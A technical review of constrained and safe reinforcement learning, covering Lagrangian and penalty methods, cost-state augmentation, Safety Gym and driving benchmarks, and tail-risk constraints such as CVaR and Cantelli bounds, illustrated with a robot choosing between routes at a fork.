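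Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't tell her what to play. But if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper. She can avoid being exploited only by mixing the three moves evenly. In the constrained problem, the robot corresponds to Alice and the penalty on cost to Bob. At a penalty of 100 per collision, both routes give the robot the same penalised return, but if it always took the short one, a higher penalty would lower that return.

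Geibel and Wysotzki note that with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. Szepesvári expects randomised decisions to be hard to justify in self-driving cars, because they make it harder to explain what the car did and to hold someone accountable. But giving up randomness can greatly reduce the return, and it makes the problem harder to solve. He proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy exists that meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem.

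The arguments above don't refute every form of the reward hypothesis, because they concern rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and the designer partly decides what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it.

### Memory in place of chance

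Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a patrol task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and in a region it can stay or return to the base.

Suppose a step at the base earns 1 point and the designer sets the points for a step in each region. No choice of points makes the agent patrol properly. If both regions earn less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little to spend a third in each region. If one region earns more than 1 and more than the other, the agent goes there and never leaves. If both earn exactly 1, every policy earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer the proper patrol.

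An agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would solve the task. An agent with memory could also solve it by repeating a cycle of one step at the base, two in the first region, one at the base, and two in the second region. Similarly, a robot at the fork could count its trips and take the short route on every fourth one, without any randomness.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply this memory by adding the Lagrange multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns the best response to many different multiplier values. The multipliers keep changing after training, so each one is a running record of how far the agent has fallen short of a requirement. The trained agent's normal operation includes the cycling that made it risky to stop an ordinary multiplier method at an arbitrary update.

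The agent provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability one and earns an average reward within η_λB²/2 of the best possible, where η_λ is the multipliers' step size and B bounds how far any single step can be from its requirement. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

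This suits requirements that the agent can check as it works, such as time spent in a region, but is much less suited to rare collisions. At the fork with a limit of 0.5%, each trip without a collision would lower the penalty slightly, and each collision would raise it 199 times as much. The robot would take the short route until it collided, after 50 trips on average, and then take the long route for about 150. The long-run collision rate would be right, but the robot would become cautious only after a collision.

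### Adding the cost so far to the state

Another approach records the cost since the start of the episode. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add this running total to the state and penalise only episodes that exceed the limit. With R for the ordinary return of an episode, D for its total cost and d for the limit, the agent receives

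R if D ≤ d, and R − λD if D > d.

To produce this result step by step, the algorithm subtracts nothing from the reward until the running total passes the limit. At that step it subtracts λ times the whole total, and afterwards λ times each new cost. Suppose the limit is 4, λ is 1 and every step near a hazard costs 1. The first four such steps bring no penalty, the fifth loses 5 points and the sixth loses 1. An agent needs to observe its running total to use the first four steps and then move away, because otherwise it can't tell the fourth step from the fifth.

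*Saute RL*, which appeared earlier in the comparison of PID controllers, uses the same idea with a harsher penalty. Yu, Bae and Lee describe it as setting the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its cost budget. The aim is to keep every episode within the limit, not just the average across episodes.

A penalty in the reward can reproduce a cost limit that applies to every episode. If the state includes the running total of cost, the agent must never enter the states where that total exceeds the limit, as in the zero-risk problem. Jiang and colleagues proved that an infinite λ gives the best policy among those that never exceed the limit, if any exist.

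For a limit on the average, their guarantee is weaker. They derived a finite λ above which the best policy of the penalised problem always meets the limit, but that policy needn't have the highest return. At the fork with a collision limit of 0.5%, their formula gives

λ ≥ (10 − 8)/0.005 = 400.

The numerator is the best return without any limit minus the best return with no collisions. At λ = 400 the robot always takes the long route, which is safe but earns 8 instead of 8.5.

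The running total adds nothing here because it stays at zero until a collision, which ends the episode. Any trip with a collision exceeds the limit and incurs a penalty of λ × 1, and all other trips incur none, so the method reduces to an ordinary one-off penalty. The routes tie at λ = 100, as before.

A later version of the work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, compares this penalty with a Lagrangian one in a small example. Two paths each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the agent must take each path at least 10% of the time. The Lagrangian penalty applies to all three paths, so λ has to exceed 2.5 before the agent prefers the third. The new penalty does not apply to the third path, so λ only has to exceed 1. Both penalties then give the same policy, with an average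 reward of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8).

Jiang and colleagues present the smaller λ as an advantage, and it may well speed up learning. But neither penalty produces the best policy under a limit on average cost. An agent that took the third path half the time would have an average cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

They also changed the penalty so that it applies only to the excess over the cost limit. Each value of λ then gives the best policy for some limit on the average excess or, in another variant, on the probability of exceeding the cost limit. As with any fixed weight, though, λ determines which limit the policy satisfies.

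### A fixed reward for an average limit

Yu, Bae and Lee found a way to enforce an average limit with a reward function that never changes. Their running total, z, covers the agent's whole working life instead of one episode. It rises when the cost of a step is above the allowed average and falls when it is below. The reward for a step is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the total after the step. Φ is a Huber function, which is zero while z is negative, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. The straight part keeps the penalty for any single step bounded, however far the agent has gone over.

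In the sum of these rewards, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total of the ordinary rewards minus Φ of the final excess. At the fork, let the cost again be the number of steps near the hazard, with a limit of 1 per trip. Replacing a long trip with a short one gains 2 points and adds 5 to the final excess, so it is worthwhile only while Φ rises by less than 0.4 per unit. If Φ reaches that slope at z = 40, the robot will end up about 40 units over the limit in total, which averages 0.04 per trip after 1,000 trips and 0.00004 after a million.

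For an agent that has to learn how its environment works, the total excess over the cost limit and the total loss of reward have both been proved to grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the averages per step shrink towards zero. The proof requires a finite number of states and known reward and cost functions. It also allows the agent to exceed the limit for a while if it makes up for this later.

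### What these methods achieve in practice

Jiang and colleagues added their penalty to two standard algorithms and called the results Safe DQN and Safe SAC. In a grid world where falling into a pit had a cost of between 1 and 1.5 and the limit was 2, both met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier constrained methods exceeded it. One of them got more reward, but its cost was more than twice the limit.

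In two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, Safe SAC had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO's reward was about as high, but its cost exceeded the limit. Safe SAC's result isn't due to the penalty alone, because the method also rejects actions if the cost so far plus the predicted future cost would exceed the limit. The penalty weight must also be chosen carefully. In the grid world, weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, but 0.001 had almost no effect, and the researchers warn that suitable values differ between environments.

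Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, don't subtract a penalty but multiply each reward by a weight that depends on cost. Their method, SMPO, adds the cost so far to a critic's prediction of future cost. If the sum is x and the limit is d, the weight is

(1 − b^(x − d)) × b^d/(b^d − 1),

where b is a constant, usually 3. With a limit of 25, the weight is almost 1 for most of the range, about 0.67 at a predicted total of 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The agent keeps nearly its full reward until it is about to exceed the limit, and then loses points for the same behaviour.

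The prediction lets the weight fall before the agent incurs the cost. Because the weight is a smooth function of the critic's estimate, training can also adjust the policy directly to reduce predicted cost. When Zhang and Guo removed this direct adjustment, rewards rose much more slowly.

On six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, SMPO kept the average cost close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. CPO earned more on some tasks but far exceeded the limit. Zhang and Guo ran each method only three times per task. They also started SMPO with a limit of 50 and lowered it to 25 over 50 rounds of training. When they tested a fixed limit on two tasks, SMPO earned much less reward on the harder one.

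The formula works as intended only if rewards are positive. Angulo and colleagues' car gets a reward of −1 per step, so a weight of −2 would give it 2 points for every step over the limit. SMPO's reward also depends on the cost so far, but its policy doesn't observe that cost, so the agent can't become more careful as its budget runs out. At the fork, the robot makes only one decision, and the weight for each route doesn't depend on how often the robot takes the other. SMPO therefore gives it no more reason than a fixed penalty would to take the short route on exactly a quarter of its trips.

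## What behaviour does each signal produce in experiments?

In published experiments, agents have stayed still, driven too fast, passed very close to obstacles, taken long detours or incurred as much cost as the limit allowed. A one-off collision penalty and a cost limit can differ in when the signal is given, where it is recorded, how it combines with the reward, and whether the event ends the episode. Most experiments change several of these at once, or change something else instead, so it is hard to tell which signal caused a behaviour.

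### The same cost with a fixed weight or a limit

The cleanest comparisons keep the cost the same and change how it combines with the reward. Achiam and colleagues did this with the Ant robot on the Circle task. They subtracted the cost from the reward at fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50, and compared the results with CPO, which recalculates the cost's weight at every update to meet a limit. All versions used a trust region and the same shaped cost, which the robot could incur at every step.

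With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a weight between these two without anyone having to guess it.

The fork has a similar switch, at a weight of 0.4 for each step near the hazard. But the robot at the fork earns 8 after the switch, whereas the Ant earned nothing, even though an Ant trained with CPO earned rewards at an acceptable cost. One likely explanation is that an untrained robot incurs costs whenever it tries to run, so at a weight of 5 it does better by not trying. CPO does not penalise cost until the policy is close to the limit, so the robot can learn to run first.

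This is evidence against badly chosen fixed weights but not against one-off penalties, because every version used a per-step cost. The search was also coarse, with only three weights, and a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. Spoor and colleagues searched much more finely, and their best fixed weight did only somewhat worse than an ordinary multiplier.

*CRLLK* (2025) made a similar comparison with a simulated robot car that used a camera to keep to its lane and avoid obstacles. One version had a fixed reward, while the other had separate costs for straying from the lane and for collisions, each with its own multiplier. In 100 test episodes, averaged over two training runs, the constrained version drove further, stayed closer to its lane and collided less. A different trade-off between progress and safety wouldn't explain why the fixed-reward version did worse on all three measures. Its reward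 was probably a poor match for the task, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.

### What Safety Gym measured

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to test constrained algorithms on a common set of tasks. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. It can be a simple point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car, or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Depending on the task, it has to avoid danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

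The cost is 1 at every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Time spent in a danger zone and a brief knock against a gremlin count towards the same total. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robot hits. The limit on the total cost is 25, or 2.5% of the steps.

The table shows averages over 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty, with three training runs for each. PPO and TRPO do not use the cost in training. TRPO is an older algorithm that, like PPO, limits the size of each update. All figures are relative to PPO, and excess cost is the cost above the limit.

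| Agent | Return | Excess cost after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly met the cost limit but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO does worse than the Lagrangian agents despite its higher return.

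Meeting the cost limit reduced return much more as the tasks became harder. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's return at the lower difficulty and 15% at the higher one, where there were more hazards. With the Doggo robot, it earned only 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Doggo learned to walk and complete tasks when there was no limit, so the robot itself was not the problem. CPO did worse than PPO on both return and cost with Doggo, earning 55% of PPO's return with slightly more excess cost.

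Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than those in the original CPO experiments. They also left out the learned cost shaping that had corrected most of the remaining error in the original experiments. In later navigation tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO exceeded its limit by at most about a third, so its failures on Safety Gym may be partly due to the implementation.

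Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark as practical support for penalties. They write that penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO, and that their theorem reconciles such results with theory. The Lagrangian agents did outperform CPO at meeting the limit, but those agents used an adaptive penalty, and Ray and colleagues did not train any agent with a fixed penalty.

The theorem is about a fixed penalty for a failure that must never happen. Safety Gym allows 25 dangerous steps per episode and lets the robot carry on after each one. Its experiments therefore compare two ways of enforcing a cost limit and are not evidence for or against a fixed penalty.

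### What later benchmarks changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added running tasks with a speed limit to the navigation tasks. A robot can exceed the limit at every step without hitting anything, so a collision penalty would not apply.

*CRAX* moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times as fast and allows stronger tests. It trains each agent for 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for the simpler robots in Safety Gym, and repeats each run ten times instead of three. It also adds costs for rising above a certain height and for touching the ground with the wrong limb.

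*CRAX* compares PPOCost, an agent trained with a fixed penalty, with six constrained methods under a cost limit of 25. PPOCost subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward and otherwise trains like ordinary PPO. The best method on a task is the one with the highest reward among those whose average cost is below 25. None of the seven methods was best on every task.

So no method of enforcing a limit has proved best in general. But this doesn't show that a fixed weight works as well as a limit, because a method that was mediocre on every task would also be consistent with this result. The comparison again uses the same cost timing for all agents, so it can't show whether a sparse signal would have changed their behaviour.

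### Penalising collisions or ruling out dangerous actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) tested true one-off penalties. A simulated car had to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car or both. It could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. It received a reward of 1 for completing the turn, a penalty of between 1 and 5 for a collision, and sometimes a small penalty for each action.

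The alternative was to remove dangerous actions from the car's choices. Before training, the researchers used a model of how the other road users move to calculate, for each action in each situation, the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision. The car could then choose only actions with a probability above 0.9999, or the safest action if none qualified. This resembles the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, except that the probabilities come from a model, not from experience.

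The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated turns in each situation.

| Other road users | Collisions with a penalty | Steps with a penalty | Collisions with restricted actions | Steps with restricted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Car | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0% | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0% | 28.5 |

The restricted car was safer and faster with a pedestrian, but took about 50% longer with another car. Its safety came from the restriction rather than from learning, because a car that chose randomly among the permitted actions also had no collisions, although it took 87 steps when both the pedestrian and the other car were present. Zero collisions in 10,000 turns is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

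Raising the penalty did not produce the same behaviour. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was still faster than choosing at random among the permitted actions. With a penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position.

The reward favoured driving over staying put. Suppose a car collides on 0.96% of turns and completes the rest. Even with a penalty of 5, its average return would be about 0.94 before any penalties for individual actions, whereas a car that stays put gets nothing. The car therefore failed to find a much better policy. The penalty probably discouraged it from driving early in training, which is why Jaeger and colleagues keep their collision penalty small.

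This experiment changes more than the signal. The restricted car benefits from a model of the traffic, which neither a penalty nor a cost limit normally requires, and it has to meet a limit on a probability at each decision instead of a limit on average cost over an episode. Its success shows how much a good model helps, but is little evidence of how a per-step cost would have performed.

### Driving without an explicit collision penalty

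*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dense reward could replace the collision penalty. A simulated car learned to drive in a town with 20 each of other vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. During training, an AI model scored how well an overhead view matched a description of a clear road and one of a crash. If the front camera showed a pedestrian, a cyclist or certain other hazards, a second model described the risk, and the system also scored how well the camera image matched that description.

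The combined score set a target speed. The reward was the product of four numbers between 0 and 1, which measured how well the car matched that speed, kept to the centre of its lane, followed the direction of the road and avoided swerving. When the models detected a dangerous scene, they lowered the target speed, so the car was rewarded for slowing down before any contact.

The full version also gave a large negative reward for a collision. When Huang and colleagues removed it, hitting a vehicle still ended the episode. This acted as an implicit penalty because the remaining rewards were never negative, so ending the episode could only lose reward. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no consequence, and the episode continued.

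In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 23% of episodes at the end of training had a vehicle collision, and 27% had at least one collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Cars trained with two other methods under the same conditions hit these vulnerable road users in 33% and 34% of episodes. The dense reward probably helped, but a car that collides this often has not learned to drive safely. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it learned to avoid collisions by recognising danger is therefore stronger than their results support.

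The explicit penalty made little difference in the final tests, which used ten routes and three training runs. The car completed 50% of the routes without the penalty and 57% with it, and averaged 0.20 collisions per route in both cases. Its average speed at impact was 0.7 km/h without the penalty and 1.8 km/h with it. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

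The experiment has no cost limit, so it can't show whether one would have worked better. It does show that designers can sometimes remove an explicit collision penalty with little loss of performance if the reward already discourages dangerous driving and crashes still end the episode. Even with the penalty, the skill transferred poorly to four unfamiliar towns, where the car completed only about 6% of its routes, though it collided at lower speeds than the two comparison methods did.

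### Refusing to move

Huang and colleagues trained a car with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so standing still earned the highest possible return, 0. On the test routes, the car averaged 0.45 km/h and covered about 1.5 metres per drive. *DriveMind* (2025) also found that this reward led to speeds near zero, and attributed this to the lack of any positive reward for driving.

A dense signal can have the same effect. LORD, another method tested by Huang and colleagues, penalises the car according to how closely each scene resembles a description of danger. The car averaged 0.36 km/h and 4 metres per drive. It received a signal long before any collision, but no reward for progress. In these two cases, the missing reward explains the behaviour better than the timing of the penalty does.

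Bouton and colleagues' car did have such a reward, but the car did not learn to earn it when the collision penalty was too large. The Ant with a cost weight of 5 probably had a similar problem. PPO-Lagrangian's return of zero with Doggo shows that a cost limit doesn't necessarily prevent this.

Collision counts can make an agent that barely moves look safe. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the car with the collision-only reward averaged 0.07 collisions per drive, while their own system averaged 0.20. However, the collision-only car covered just 45 metres in 30 drives, with about two collisions, while their own system had about six collisions in 5.6 kilometres.

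### Driving too fast

Agents drive recklessly when the rewards for speed or progress outweigh the collision penalty. One reward that Huang and colleagues tested combines a bonus for speed with penalties for collisions, poor lane-keeping and abrupt steering. *DriveMind* describes the collision penalty as the largest of these. The car trained with this reward was the fastest in the tests, at 24 km/h, and completed half of its routes. It averaged 0.5 collisions per drive, at an average impact speed of 16 km/h.

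A bonus at every step can outweigh a large one-off penalty, as in the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. A per-step cost does not prevent reckless behaviour if its weight is too low, as the Ant with a weight of 1 showed.

The same reward design can also lead to different behaviour in different studies. ASAP-RL rewards progress and overtaking, and penalises collisions and leaving the road. In *DriveMind*, it produced fast, aggressive driving with many collisions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent trained with it drove an average of only 25 metres and completed no routes. Both studies used PPO for training, so the difference must come from the traffic, the implementation or other details of training.

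In the tests, this second car hit objects at 7 km/h, averaged over collisions only. Huang and colleagues describe it as creeping into objects at very low speed, citing an average collision speed of 0.04 km/h during training, but that average includes every step without a collision as zero.

### Passing too close or going too far round

Hao's robot arm skimmed the pillars when its reward penalised only contact. The potential field kept its advantage over this contact penalty when the arm could observe the pillars' position and size, so hiding that information does not fully explain the difference. The advantage also held with three different training algorithms.

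Hao expects a limit to help only if the cost depends on the gap between the agent and the obstacle, but did not test a constrained method. A limit on the number of collisions would have the same weakness as a collision penalty, since both signals are zero until contact. If the cost began at a fixed distance, the agent would probably skim the edge of the costly zone instead of the obstacle.

Agents behave in the opposite way when a signal also discourages safe approaches. Hao's arm, for example, took longer paths with the potential field. Bouton and colleagues' restricted car could not take a different route, so it took more time when another car was present. Some of that extra time improved safety, since the penalised car was faster but collided on 1 turn in 500.

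### Using up the permitted cost

An agent that meets its cost limit has no incentive to reduce danger further. For example, CPO's point robot stayed almost exactly at its limit, and the Ant robot in tests by Belouadah and colleagues finished just below its limit under both PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO.

Ray and colleagues regard a cost limit as a natural way to express safety requirements. They think there is usually a point beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that point. This is reasonable if the designer knows where the point is, but if the limit is a guess, the agent will still incur cost up to the limit whenever doing so brings even slightly more reward.

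For example, suppose the fork had a third route with a return of 9.8 and no danger, and the limit were 5 steps near the hazard. The robot would still take the short route, accepting all 5 dangerous steps for an extra 0.2 points of return. With a fixed weight of 0.1 per dangerous step, it would take the third route, because the short one would be worth 9.5.

Agents don't always use up the cost limit. Under CSPO, the Hopper robot finished far below it and still earned more reward than under CPO, C-TRPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

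### The missing comparison

The table summarises what each comparison changed. Replacing a fixed weight with a limit changes both the record and the combination.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, fixed weights or CPO | Record and combination | Timing and termination |
| *CRLLK*, fixed reward or multipliers | Record and combination, possibly other reward terms | The driving task |
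| Ray and colleagues, Lagrangian agents or CPO | How the algorithm enforces the limit | All four choices |
| *CRAX*, PPOCost or constrained methods | Record and combination | Timing and termination |
| Bouton and colleagues, penalty or restricted actions | Record and combination, plus a model of the traffic | The driving task |
| Hao, with or without the potential field | Timing | Record, combination and termination |
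| Huang and colleagues, with or without the penalty | Size of the penalty, and termination for vulnerable road users | Dense reward |

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a terminal collision penalty directly with a constrained per-step cost on the same task. Such an experiment would also need intermediate versions, such as a terminal collision under a limit and a per-step cost at a fixed weight, to show which of the four choices mattered.

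*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses one of these intermediate versions for its constrained baselines, which include PPO-Lagrangian. A robot incurs a cost of 1 when a failure such as a fall ends the episode, and the limit is 0.05, which allows one failure in every 20 episodes if discounting is ignored. The cost is as sparse as a collision penalty, but the algorithm has to find how heavily to weight it against the reward.

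The reward on the final step differs between the robots. HalfCheetah loses 1 point when it fails, so it has both a one-off penalty and a cost limit for the same failure. Go1, a four-legged robot, receives 0. Ant still receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small penalties for movement and contact, so its reward can be positive on the step where it fails.

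## Why can a policy within its cost limit still be dangerous?

A cost limit usually applies to an average, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose every step in a hazard zone costs 1 and the limit is 1 per episode. A steady policy spends one step in the zone in every episode. An erratic policy avoids the zone in 99 out of 100 episodes but spends 100 steps in a row there in the other. Both average 1 per episode, so both meet the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) describes this as balancing rare, catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs.

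Moving the cost into the reward does not help, because an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer a penalty of 1 in every episode over a penalty of 100 in one episode out of a hundred. Both reduce its return by an average of 1 point per episode.

This is a problem only if the assigned costs are too low for the harm. If 100 steps in the zone are 100 times as bad as one step, the designer has no reason to prefer either policy. But harm often grows faster than the number of steps. A robot that can withstand one second beside a furnace may not withstand a hundred. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) gives the example of a system that fails once its total cost passes some level. If two policies have the same average cost, the one whose cost varies more then fails more often. The designer can either make the cost grow faster for long or severe violations, or limit something other than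 the average.

### Measuring the longest violation

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest of these ratios in each batch of episodes and average over batches:

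EMCC = E[max over the batch of (longest run / episode length)].

If episodes last 200 steps, the steady policy's ratio is always 0.005, while the erratic policy's is 0.5 in a bad episode and 0 otherwise. With ten episodes per batch, EMCC is about 0.048 for the erratic policy, nearly ten times the steady policy's. But with one episode per batch, both policies score 0.005, because EMCC is then just an average over all episodes. Eckel and colleagues therefore also average only the highest values, such as the top 10%.

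The experiments covered five algorithms, with three training runs each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and four versions of a new task, Circle2D. In Circle2D, the reward rises towards the centre of a circular zone, but each step inside the zone incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The best permitted route goes round the zone to a corridor on the far side.

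On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both incurred a cost on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's longest violations lasted about half an episode. CPO's EMCC was lower even though CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, which tends to raise CPO's maximum. However, WCSAC's final policy had a lower average cost than CPO's, at 0.01 compared with 8.28.

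EMCC can also make a bad policy look good. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score late in training, 0.19, because it took a short path straight through the zone, but its cost of 9 per episode was well above the limit. On PointCircle, a Safety-Gymnasium task, an off-policy Lagrangian algorithm scored 0.21 late in training, compared with 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But the off-policy algorithm's violations, though short, were so numerous that it finished with an average cost of 182 against a limit of 25.

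### Limiting the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. If α is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst, the limit becomes

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of an episode. With α at 10%, CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 10 for the erratic one, whose ten worst episodes in a hundred consist of one with a cost of 100 and nine with none. With α at 1%, it is 1 and 100.

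TRC, the method of Kim and Oh, applies this limit within a trust region, much as CPO does for the average. To avoid estimating the tail directly, it assumes that episode costs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

CVaR_α ≈ μ + σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a fraction α of the curve below it. The algorithm needs only two cost critics, one for the total cost and one for its square.

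The assumption is poor for rare disasters. The erratic policy's cost has a standard deviation of about 9.95. At the α of 12.5% that Kim and Oh used, the formula overstates the tail, giving 17.4 when the true value is 8. Further into the tail, at 1%, it badly understates the true value of 100, giving only 27.5.

In Safety Gym, Kim and Oh trained robots to reach goals among eight hazard areas, with a limit of 0.025 violations per step. The point robot trained with CPO averaged 0.020, within the limit, but its CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, was 0.058. With TRC, the average was 0.003 and the CVaR was 0.017.

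The policies also had to drive a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, to a goal among obstacles. CPO hit an obstacle in 4 of 10 runs and TRC in none. WCSAC had no collisions either, but its total reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

During the Jackal's training, a crash ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps left, so the robot could not lower its total cost by crashing early.

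Tetteh and Fleming (2026) later applied the same test to standard algorithms in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They count a policy as tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the cost limit. They use this test to find policies that meet the limit on average across all episodes but exceed it in their worst 10%.

### Limiting the probability of a high cost

A designer can instead limit how often an episode's cost exceeds a level ℓ:

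P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

With ℓ = 1, the probability is 0 for the steady policy and 1% for the erratic one. The erratic policy violates a limit of 0.5% but satisfies a limit of 2%, and it would still satisfy the 2% limit if the bad episode had a cost of 10,000.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce this limit through the mean and variance. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a result far above the mean for any distribution with a finite variance. A policy meets the limit if

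μ ≤ ℓ and (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

The steady policy has no variance, so it passes at ℓ = 1. The erratic policy has a variance of 99. At ε = 2%, the left side of the second condition is 49 × 99 = 4,851, so the policy passes only if ℓ is at least 70.6. The table gives the lowest ℓ that each policy can meet.

| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most ℓ | 1 | 1 |
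| Cost above ℓ in at most 2% of episodes | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 2% at most ℓ | 1 | 50 |
| Cantelli condition at 2% | 1 | 70.6 |

Tangri and Calliess show that this order holds in general for the last three rows. Every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the probability limit. The average limit is not part of this order, because a policy can meet a probability limit and still exceed an average limit.

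The experiments compared Canary with CPO and CVaR-CPO on three simulated tasks, with ε = 2% and 30 training runs per method. CPO enforced the probability limit directly by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode that exceeded ℓ, while CVaR-CPO limited CVaR. The table shows how often episodes exceeded ℓ in the second half of training, with the average return in brackets.

| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
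|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with limited battery | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Navigation among hazards | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Icy grid | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Canary was the only method whose average stayed below 2% on every task, but it had the lowest return of the three. On the Ant and navigation tasks, every run still broke the Cantelli condition. That condition is stricter than the probability limit, so a policy can break it and still meet the limit.

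The results also show that assuming a normal distribution can greatly underestimate how often violations occur. With the Ant's mean and standard deviation, a normal distribution would give a violation in roughly one episode in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Limiting the chance of any violation

For some hazards, the first violation is the disaster. A crashed aircraft is no worse for staying on the ground longer. A joint chance constraint therefore limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode:

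P(every state in the episode is safe) ≥ α,

where α is now the required probability of safety. If the hazard zone is unsafe, the steady policy never has a safe episode, while the erratic policy is safe in 99% of them. This constraint therefore prefers the erratic policy, which is right if entering the zone is fatal and wrong if only long stays do damage.

The constraint can also lead an agent to fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two actions. One takes no effort but always fails, and the other takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds half of the time. If the designer requires success in 25% of runs, the agent minimizes its average effort by trying in only half of the runs and giving up in the rest.

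Schmid and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the effort spent on failed runs. The agent then gains nothing by giving up, so it can try every time and succeed in 50% of runs. If several policies are equally good by this standard, a second calculation selects the safest. The algorithm solves the problem by adding the effort so far to the state.

In simulations on four maps, a robot had to reach a target without entering an unsafe area in at least 60% of runs. Runs that didn't reach the target within 15 steps also counted as unsafe. On the simplest map, the standard method spent an average of 0.96 units of effort on failed runs, mostly because the robot stayed near the start until time ran out rather than entering an unsafe area. The new method spent 6.85, because its failed runs were real attempts to reach the target. Successful runs took 1% to 24% less effort with the new method, depending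 on the map.

An average limit can guarantee a joint chance constraint, but only if it is very strict. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Boole's inequality to show that

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

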